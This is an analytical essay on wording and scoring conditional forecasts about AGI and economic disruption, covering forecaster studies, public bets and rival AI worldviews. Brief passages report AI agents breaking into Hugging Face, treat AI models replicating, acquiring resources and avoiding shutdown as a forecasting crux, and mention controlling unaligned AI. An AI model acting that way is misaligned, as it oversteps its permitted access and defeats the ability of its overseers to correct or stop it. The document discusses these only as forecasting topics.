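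Definitions of transformative AI break this rule most clearly. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's growth-based definition, the chance of world output passing the 115% mark given transformative AI is 100%. The Metaculus user nostramus quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition in the background to a question. It covers software that would raise world growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere that was profitable. Such software might not produce that growth, because regulators could keep it out of most industries. But a resolver would have to estimate the software's economic effect to decide whether it qualified, and the most convincing evidence would be the growth itself.

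OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which can be read in two ways. If the systems only have to be capable of the work, AGI could exist while most firms ignored it. If they have to be doing the work, a YES means that machines have already taken over most of the economy, which largely answers any question about jobs. A drafter can choose the first reading by having systems tested outside the workplace on a list of tasks. The list should be fixed on the day the question opens, because AI can change which work is valuable. For example, if software does bookkeeping very cheaply, bookkeeping will make up very little of the economy's value.

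Disruption can affect whether a system meets a cost limit, even if the limit doesn't mention disruption. LEAP's limit is five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Suppose an accountant costs $40 an hour and an AI system that can replace her costs $100, which is under the $200 limit. If AI then drives accountants' pay down to $15, the limit falls to $75 and the same system no longer qualifies. The drafter can prevent this by using wages from the year the question opens, adjusted for inflation. A cost limit also makes disruption more likely given AGI, because firms adopt cheap systems sooner. Forecasters should take this into account, since it is a real connection between the two events.

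Wording the two events separately isn't enough if the same people rule on both. A panel that votes on AGI during a wave of layoffs will probably treat the layoffs as evidence of AGI. It's safer to settle AGI with test results and disruption with official statistics. Metaculus' weaker AGI question would work well for this because its criteria include an SAT score, which doesn't depend on GDP.

The disruption criterion shouldn't contain AGI either. If only disruption "caused by AGI" counts, disruption without AGI is impossible by definition.

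### Two forecasters who agree about AGI

Suppose two forecasters, Asha and Ben, both give AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.5. Asha gives disruption a probability of 0.6 if AGI arrives and 0.05 if it doesn't. Ben gives it 0.1 and 0.04. Multiplying these numbers gives each forecaster's joint forecast, which is a probability for every combination of the two events. For example, Asha's probability of AGI with disruption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

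| Outcome | Asha | Ben | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and disruption | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 in Asha's favour |
| AGI without disruption | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 in Ben's favour |
| Disruption without AGI | 0.025 | 0.02 | 1.25 in Asha's favour |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0.48 | About 1 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave. If both events occur, a reader who had trusted Asha and Ben equally should give Asha's view a probability of 6/7, or 86%. If AGI arrives without disruption, the same reader should give Ben's view a probability of 69%. This outcome is weaker evidence because Asha gave a 40% chance of no disruption if AGI arrived. If neither event occurs, the reader learns almost nothing about which forecaster was right.

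The AGI question alone could never separate Asha and Ben. They gave the same answer, so they will get the same score whatever happens.

A question about disruption alone would separate them, since Asha's overall probability is 32.5% and Ben's is 7%, but it wouldn't show why they disagree. Suppose a third forecaster, Carl, gives AGI a 10% chance, and gives disruption a 60% chance with AGI and 1% without it. His overall probability of disruption is also about 7%, although he agrees with Asha about what AGI would do. Someone who saw only the disruption forecasts would wrongly conclude that Carl agrees with Ben.

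A loose AGI criterion makes the outcome less informative. Suppose the criterion would resolve YES in 20% of the cases in which AGI hasn't arrived, whether or not there is disruption. Asha's probability of a YES without disruption is then 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.295, and Ben's is 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.546. The ratio in Ben's favour falls from 2.25 to 1.85. Asha could say with some justification that the system wasn't real AGI, but the lower ratio already accounts for that possibility.

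### Four answers or a pair of questions

A platform can offer the four outcomes as answers to one multiple-choice question. On Metaculus, a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%, and the score depends only on the probability given to the correct answer.

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes the other format, the conditional pair. A "parent" question supplies the condition and a "child" question supplies the outcome. Forecasters answer the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves YES and once assuming it resolves NO. In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

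Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true and treats the other as annulled. Metaculus later allowed the child to have a numerical answer, such as a growth rate, but the parent still has to be a yes-or-no question. A drafter therefore has to turn "When will AGI arrive?" into something like "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" before using it as a parent.

If the platform also scores the parent, the two formats give the same total loss under the logarithmic rule. Suppose both AGI and disruption occur. On the four-outcome question, Asha's loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.204. On separate questions, her losses are −ln 0.5, or 0.693, for her forecast of AGI and −ln 0.6, or 0.511, for her forecast of disruption given AGI, which add up to 1.204.

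The pair is usually easier to answer. A labour economist with no opinion on when AGI will arrive can still forecast what it would do to employment. The four-outcome question gives everyone a score and prevents anyone from submitting contradictory probabilities. It suits a bet between two people who both have views on AGI and its effects.

Neither format helps if nobody can settle whether AGI arrived, because the platform can't determine which conditional question to score or which of the four joint answers is right. Both forecasters can then explain away a wrong forecast, as they could before.

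Forecasters have little incentive to research questions with unlikely conditions, because those questions are rarely scored. Suppose a week of research would improve a forecaster's expected score on "disruption if AGI arrives" by 0.2 if AGI does arrive. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline, the research improves her overall expected score by only 0.01. Someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive can enter any number, since she expects never to be scored on it.

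Conditional markets that use real money have the same problem. They usually refund traders if the condition fails. Suppose a YES share costs 40 cents, and a trader thinks it will be worth 50 cents if AGI arrives, which she considers 10% likely. Her expected profit is one cent per share. If the market holds her 40 cents for four years, she gives up nearly seven cents in interest at 4% a year.

A reader can also work out a conditional probability from two ordinary contracts. If a contract on "AGI and disruption" trades at 3 cents and one on AGI trades at 10 cents, the implied chance of disruption given AGI is 30%. But an error of one cent in the price of the joint contract would move that figure to 20% or 40%, so the method works poorly for unlikely events.

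Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI, most of which also assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction. In late October 2026, each question had between 14 and 168 forecasters, less than a tenth as many as either of Metaculus' two main questions on the date of AGI. The date questions are four years older and much better known, so being conditional on AGI can't be the only reason the five-year questions have fewer forecasters.

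With so few forecasters, a handful of people can change the result. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had 32 forecasters in an earlier copy and 35 by late October 2026. Between the two, the median fell from 9.4% to 7.4% and the upper quartile fell from 23.3% to 11.6%.

### How long to wait for disruption

People who agree that AGI will transform the economy may disagree about whether it will take two years or twenty, so the question needs a time limit. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) allows 15 years for growth to reach at least 30% in a single year. In June 2025, its 174 forecasters put the chance at 58%. A long window gives slow effects time to appear, but it delays the answer and allows more time for something other than AI to cause the disruption.

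A short window can miss most of the change, particularly if the question asks for an average. Four years of 3% growth followed by one year of 25% growth average only 7.1% a year.

The scheduled resolution date also has to leave enough time for the window to end. Metaculus plans to resolve its five-year growth question on January 1, 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2030 for the five years to be over. In late October 2026, the median forecast for the stronger AGI question was November 8, 2030. If the growth question uses a similar definition of AGI, that forecast implies a nearly even chance that Metaculus will have to postpone resolution.

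The simplest approach is to use fixed dates, such as AGI by the end of 2030 and disruption by the end of 2035. But an AGI that arrived at the start of 2027 would have nine years to cause disruption, while one that arrived in December 2030 would have five. If AGI had a 15% chance of causing disruption each year, the probability of disruption by the end of 2035 would be 77% in the first case and 56% in the second.

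Fixed dates also cause a late AGI to be counted as no AGI. Suppose Asha thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, there is a 40% chance it will arrive soon afterwards. She gives a late AGI a 50% chance of causing disruption by 2035, and puts the chance of disruption at 5% if AGI doesn't arrive. Her probability of disruption if AGI misses the 2030 deadline is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. Late AGI accounts for 20 of those 23 percentage points, but the question would count all of them as disruption without AGI.

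Disruption could also come before AGI. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by the group Samotsvety, objected to splitting the danger from AI into two questions, whether AGI will arrive and whether catastrophe will follow, because an AI could cause a catastrophe before it met the definition of AGI. The group had defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, and a machine might transform the economy while a skilled judge could still tell it from a person.

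In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, forecasters estimate how many years after AGI it will take for world output to first exceed its previous peak by 25%. They can answer with a negative number if they expect this growth to come before AGI. In early 2025, the median of 63 forecasters was about four years after AGI, but they put a quarter of the probability on the growth coming at least 1.9 years before AGI.

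A question that counts only disruption after AGI would handle these cases badly. If output jumped by 25% in the year before AGI, that would set a new peak. Growth could then slow to 10% a year, and the question would resolve NO even though the world had already changed enormously.

The Manifold question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* lists various events and resolves YES for each one that happens before a system scoring above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery is available to outside customers. This works because the battery measures cognitive abilities, and none of the listed events can change a system's score.

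A four-outcome question can cover the order of events as well as the time limit:

> An AI system counts as AGI if independent tests show that it can complete at least 90% of a fixed set of office tasks as well as the median employee. AGI arrives on the day a developer first makes such a system publicly available, even if the tests come later. Disruption happens on December 31 of any year in which world output is more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. This question resolves to:
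>
> A. AGI arrives before January 1, 2031, and disruption follows within five years.
>
> B. AGI arrives before January 1, 2031, and no disruption follows within five years.
>
> C. Disruption happens before January 1, 2031, and before any AGI.
>
> D. Neither happens before January 1, 2031.

A real question would also name the tester, the task set and the source for world output. Disruption has a full five years to follow any AGI that arrives in time, and an AGI that arrives in 2032 doesn't affect the result. The main drawback is that disruption without AGI has a shorter window, so a forecaster can't compare A and C to see how much AGI raises the risk.

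### Checking that forecasts agree with one another

Anyone who answers several questions about the same two events can check whether the answers fit together. Let *A* be AGI and *D* be disruption. The product rule is

P(*A* and *D*) = P(*A*) × P(*D* | *A*)

where P(*D* | *A*) is the probability of disruption if AGI arrives. The law of total probability is

P(*D*) = P(*D* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*D* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

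For Asha, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 32.5%. Suppose she later answers 15% to a separate question on disruption. If she will trade at her stated probabilities, a trader can take money from her without knowing anything about AI. He buys ten disruption shares from her at 15 cents each, and sells her six AGI shares at 50 cents each and ten conditional shares at 60 cents each. A conditional share pays a dollar if AGI and disruption both happen, and he refunds her if AGI doesn't arrive. He makes at least $1.50 in every case.

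The contradiction shows that at least one of Asha's numbers is wrong, but not which one. She could keep her 15% by lowering the chance of disruption given AGI from 60% to 25%, which would bring her much closer to Ben. Or she could keep both conditional forecasts and lower the chance of AGI from 50% to 18%, which would bring her closer to Carl.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) recommends resolving inconsistent forecasts by going back to the evidence and reasoning behind each one. It warns that simply adjusting the numbers until they are consistent can improve one forecast at the expense of another. *The promise of conditional forecasting* doesn't force answers to be consistent. In its example, an expert gives an event a 10% chance, then thinks about a related event and arrives at 13%. The change shows that the related event mattered to her forecast.

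A crowd's medians can fail these checks even if everyone in the crowd is consistent. Suppose three forecasters all think disruption is impossible without AGI:

| Forecaster | AGI | Disruption if AGI arrives | Disruption overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Each forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, but multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, not 9%. On a real platform, the group of people answering also differs from question to question. An analyst therefore needs each person's forecasts to find contradictions.

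People contradict themselves, as the tournament's superforecasters did in their forecasts of growth by 2070 and by 2100. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) mentions the best-known example from psychology, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. A forecaster commits it by giving "AGI arrives and unemployment doubles by 2035" a higher probability than "unemployment doubles by 2035".

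These checks are especially useful for AI forecasters, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate conversations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. It counted a violation when a contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the product rule 41% of the time and the law of total probability 47% of the time.

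Newer models do better on simple checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no conjunction errors in English for three of five models, and error rates of 5% and 10% for the other two. Potash tested seven models on the law of total probability. For the two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers differed from the answers implied by their other probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Most of his items were invented puzzles with exact answers, so the models might do worse on questions about AGI.

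Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate persistent contradictions from variation caused by phrasing. Asking again and averaging the answers can reduce the variation but not the persistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large contradictions on average, but Gemini's were much more persistent.

Consistent forecasters aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer product-rule violations had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For violations of the law of total probability, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. They tested a small set of models, and the product-rule correlation is probably partly due to stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate.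 Adjusting a model's answers to remove contradictions didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), others have found that training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduces contradictions.

A consistency check is still worth running on forecasts for a question that resolves in 2050, because it is one of the few tests that can reveal a forecaster's errors before the answer is known.

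### Conditional probability and cause

A probability of disruption given AGI applies only to worlds in which AGI arrives. Those worlds may also differ from the rest in many ways, so Asha's joint forecast doesn't imply that AGI would cause the disruption.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an arms race between the United States and China. If one happens, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and disruption has a 70% chance because of blockades and broken supply chains. If not, AGI has a 20% chance and disruption has a 5% chance. AGI itself has no effect on disruption in this example.

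| | Probability | AGI | Disruption, with or without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| No arms race | 80% | 20% | 5% |

The overall chance of AGI is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The chance of AGI and disruption together is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 12%. The chance of disruption is therefore 37.5% if AGI arrives and, by the same method, 8.8% if it doesn't. A perfectly informed forecaster should report both numbers. But if a government prevented AGI to avoid disruption, the overall chance of disruption would still be 18%.

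The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, applies the same point to conditional markets in general. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* criticises futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using conditional markets, and compares it to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented example in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. Traders would be right to give an attack different odds depending on who wins, even though electing one candidate rather than the other wouldn't change the risk.

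Medical researchers deal with this by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can assign AGI to some worlds and not others. A drafter can instead add the third factor to the condition, asking about disruption with and without AGI, both when there is an arms race and when there isn't. In the example, the answers would be 70% with an arms race and 5% without one, regardless of AGI, which correctly shows that AGI has no effect. This works only for factors the drafter has thought of, and it makes each condition less likely. An arms race without AGI has only a 4% chance, so few forecasters would have much reason to study it.

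Whether this matters depends on why someone is asking. The conditional forecasts are enough to find out whether Asha or Ben has the better picture of the future, because the likelihood ratios are the same whatever caused the disruption. *Possible Worlds Series*, by amanda@ought, introduced some early conditional questions on Metaculus in 2020, partly to aid decisions, while noting how difficult it is to disentangle causes. A minister deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what the slowdown would change, and she can't learn that from Asha's 60% and 5%.

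## Using conditional forecasts to test rival beliefs

Asha and Ben are invented, but the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar exercise with real people in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 forecasters who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It asked them to look for cruxes, which in this study meant near-term questions whose answers could be expected to change each side's estimate the most. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sides finished almost as far apart as they started.

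### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

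| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

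The debate probably contributed little to the drop in the concerned group's forecast from 25% to 20%. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both sides thought it very likely by 2100, so a question about whether it will arrive by then couldn't distinguish their views. The question about fast growth, on which they differed by 41 points, looks like a better test, although timing may explain some of the gap. A sceptic who expects powerful AI in 2090 would give a low chance of 15% growth before 2070 whatever she thought AI would do to the economy.

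Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to different long-run expectations and to habits of thought that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of humans has often driven less intelligent species extinct. The researchers don't think the two sides misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The study also appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

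### The best crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. One of the strongest was whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

A YES would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median concerned participant's at 25%. A NO would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to about 23%. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

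Part of the reason is that a consistent sceptic must think large changes of mind are unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't also expect a 20% chance of raising it to 1%, because that alone would make the risk at least 0.2%.

The sceptics were also more interested in lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power, while the concerned participants were more interested in alignment research. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put extinction risk at 5% or more, and the concerned participants' question was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Neither question identifies the evidence that would persuade the superforecasters or the researchers.

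Near-term growth was a surprisingly poor crux. The median person on each side wouldn't have changed their estimate on learning whether US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw little connection between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Testing beliefs about both growth and catastrophe therefore requires separate questions.

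### Growing a conditional tree

The institute also looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, as described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. Assuming that event had happened, they named a later one that would change the probability again, and so on. The result is a tree in which each branch is a possible sequence of events.

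A separate team wrote the resolution criteria so the interviewees didn't have to. The team turned prompts such as "major progress in interpretability" into 75 forecasting questions, checked each for possible false positives and negatives, and adjusted thresholds that would have made an answer almost certain.

To compare the questions, the institute calculated how much each answer would be worth to a forecaster. If she gives an event a probability of *p* and is scored by the logarithmic rule, her expected loss is

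H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A question's value is how much learning its answer would reduce this expected loss. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it didn't, her estimate would have to be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

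| What Alice knows | Chance | Her estimate of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | | 20% | 0.500 |
| The answer is YES | 35% | 28% | 0.593 |
| The answer is NO | 65% | 15.7% | 0.435 |

If she learns the answer, her average expected loss is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435, or 0.490. The question is therefore worth about 0.010. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth the full 0.500. The question has only about 2% of that maximum value, but this would still put it among the concerned group's best.

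McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate 13 of the tree questions, though not all eight answered every question, and compared these questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as valuable as the popular ones. For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, since people usually forecast a popular question because they care about its answer, not because the answer would help them predict something else.

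One forecaster had a large effect on the result. The most valuable tree question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would be keeping many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. It scored 3.55% of the maximum on average, but that forecaster's answers gave it 25%. This forecaster thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the question's average falls to about 0.5%, and the tree questions' overall advantage falls from nine times to about six. That is still a good result for a method designed to find informative questions, but with only eight forecasters in total, adding one more could easily change it again.

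The popular questions included one on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The superforecasters gave this a 53% chance on average, but a YES would have barely changed their average estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

### What has come due

None of the tree questions has reached its deadline, the earliest of which is in 2030. The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration also run to 2030, except the one on growth before 2070. Some could resolve YES early, but there is no sign that anyone has ruled on any of them.

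The question about METR shows how hard an early ruling might be. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was close to what the question's writers feared. But the question resolves YES only if an evaluator concludes that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and a break-in doesn't establish all three. "Replicate" could also mean anything from starting a backup copy to taking over a guarded data centre.

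Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now includes the question on extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs connecting them. The series runs until 2100.

Some questions from the institute's 2022 tournament have now resolved. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that occurred. These errors are a reason to distrust both groups' timelines, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the sceptics' case rested largely on how hard it is to kill everyone.

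### Public bets

A public bet makes it harder to reinterpret a belief later. In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor made an early bet of this kind, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) leaves the detailed procedures to a Turing Test Committee. The rules also cover some odd disputes in advance, for example by excluding human contestants with machine-enhanced intelligence.

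Strict rules helped in 2014, when the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from accepting the claim, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he rejected it and published a transcript of a conversation with the chatbot.

The remaining uncertainty is partly about procedure. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. An undated copy of Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* shows a 60% chance. The Manifold market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won. The gap might reflect doubts about whether anyone will organise the test in time, or just a difference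 in when the two forecasts were made.

Gary Marcus has tried to use bets to test claims about AGI. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), other experts' support brought the pool to $500,000 within days, but Musk didn't reply. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, later agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they chose. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

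Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss is about $16,300.

To win the bet, Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, which is harder than it sounds because of what the tasks are. Seven of them include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other three are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if AI does the first seven, it must also do at least one of the other three, and the judges will have to decide what counts as, for example, Oscar-calibre. In late 2026 the deadline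 was still about a year away, and there was no sign of an early ruling.

Both bets test what AI can do, so a win for Kurzweil or Brundage would be little evidence of whether AI transforms society. The bet that William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll joined in August 2026 is on US growth, so its result would be little evidence of what AI can do. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives odds of four to one, so the fast-growth side breaks even if fast growth has a 20% chance. Moll's side could win because AI progress stalls, or because very capable AI arrives and growth stays ordinary. Only the second outcome would count strongly against the view that AGI brings explosive growth. The bettors could distinguish these outcomes by adding a smaller bet that is void unless AI passes a named test by 2031.

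A bet can also fail to test the belief that prompted it. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a €10,000 bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. If everyone is alive in 2028 and AGI hasn't arrived, he loses the bet but can reasonably keep his 90% estimate.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

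Two widely read works from April 2025 seem well suited to a conditional test. *AI 2027*, by members of the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it may still fail at routine real-world tasks at the end of 2029. They also agree that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

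That last point makes "Will strong AGI transform society?" a poor crux, because both sides would answer yes. They disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon and how quickly less capable systems will spread and improve. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the other side's theses. The table covers four of them, along with growth, which the joint statement describes.

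| Issue | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors | Could written criteria settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | Radical change within a decade | Gradual growth, year by year | Yes, with a growth threshold and a deadline |
| Spread of advanced AI | Fast | Slow, perhaps taking decades where safety matters | Yes, for a named use in a named industry |
| Pace of AI progress | Accelerates once AI automates AI research | Subject to speed limits | Partly, since the key evidence is inside companies |
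| Superintelligence | A real possibility | Of doubtful meaning or possibility | Only if both accept a list of tasks in its place |
| Controlling AI without aligning it | Not enough | Can be enough | Only a failure would be clear |

The other two theses are about whether to set aside "speculative" risks and risks that aren't immediate. These are mostly policy disagreements, which forecasts alone can't settle.

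The spread of advanced AI is probably the best subject for a conditional question, because a drafter can fix the capability first and then measure adoption. An invented example might read:

> Suppose that before January 1, 2030, a published trial in at least ten hospitals finds that one AI system reports on chest X-rays at least as accurately as the median radiologist. Three years after publication, will at least 25% of US hospitals allow AI to issue such reports without a doctor checking them? If no trial meets the condition, this question will be annulled.

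A real version of this question would name the hospital survey used to settle it. If regulators forbid unchecked reports, the question resolves NO, and that should count in favour of Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect safety concerns to slow adoption. But *AI 2027* describes systems far more capable than an X-ray reader, so a NO might be only weak evidence against it. Both sides should therefore say in advance how much a YES or a NO would change their forecasts for more general AI.

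People with rival views may not find many questions that work for both. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views or to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the other person's breakdown of the problem and filling in your own probabilities. For example, Kapoor could forecast each step from automated coding to superintelligence, and Kokotajlo could forecast each step from a working product to its routine use in hospitals. The step where their probabilities differ most would be a good candidate for a question.

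### Economists who assume rapid progress

Economists have now made similar conditional forecasts in much larger numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026: 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey covered the next 5 and 25 years and described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. The economists gave rapid progress alone about a 14% chance.

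In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts' forecast rises to around 4%.

An extra 1.5 points a year would make the economy about a third larger after 20 years, but growth would still be far below the 15% in the US growth bet. Even when they assume very capable AI, these experts seem closer to Kapoor and Narayanan than to *AI 2027*. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because AI that surpasses humans at "many" tasks could still fall well short of strong AGI. If the remaining tasks limit total output, growth could stay near 4% until AI can do those too.

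The conditional forecast also shows that a finance ministry planning for the overall average of 2.5% growth would be planning for a blend of two quite different economies. If 4% growth has a 14% chance, average growth in the other cases must be about 2.3%. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the medians as averages and assumes that the groups agree.

Growth of 4% might not do much to show which camp is right either. It would fit the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, but both the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study said that growth at that rate wouldn't change their estimates of catastrophe.

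### How far the method reaches

The most obvious complaint about conditional questions is that they take too long to resolve. Drafters can shorten the wait by using thresholds that may be reached before the deadline. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The bet's terms included company revenues, and Anthropic's grew so quickly that one bettor asked for payment well before the deadline. But questions that resolve early tend to be about revenue or capability, which are easier to measure than changes in society.

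Small groups weaken the studies more than the method. With eight forecasters, one unusual answer can determine which question looks best, but researchers can collect conditional forecasts from hundreds of people, as the economists' survey shows, and platforms can collect them from anyone willing to answer. Even a larger sample wouldn't represent all experts if researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, as the institute did in 2023. Choosing participants this way is useful for finding cruxes but not for estimating what the profession believes.

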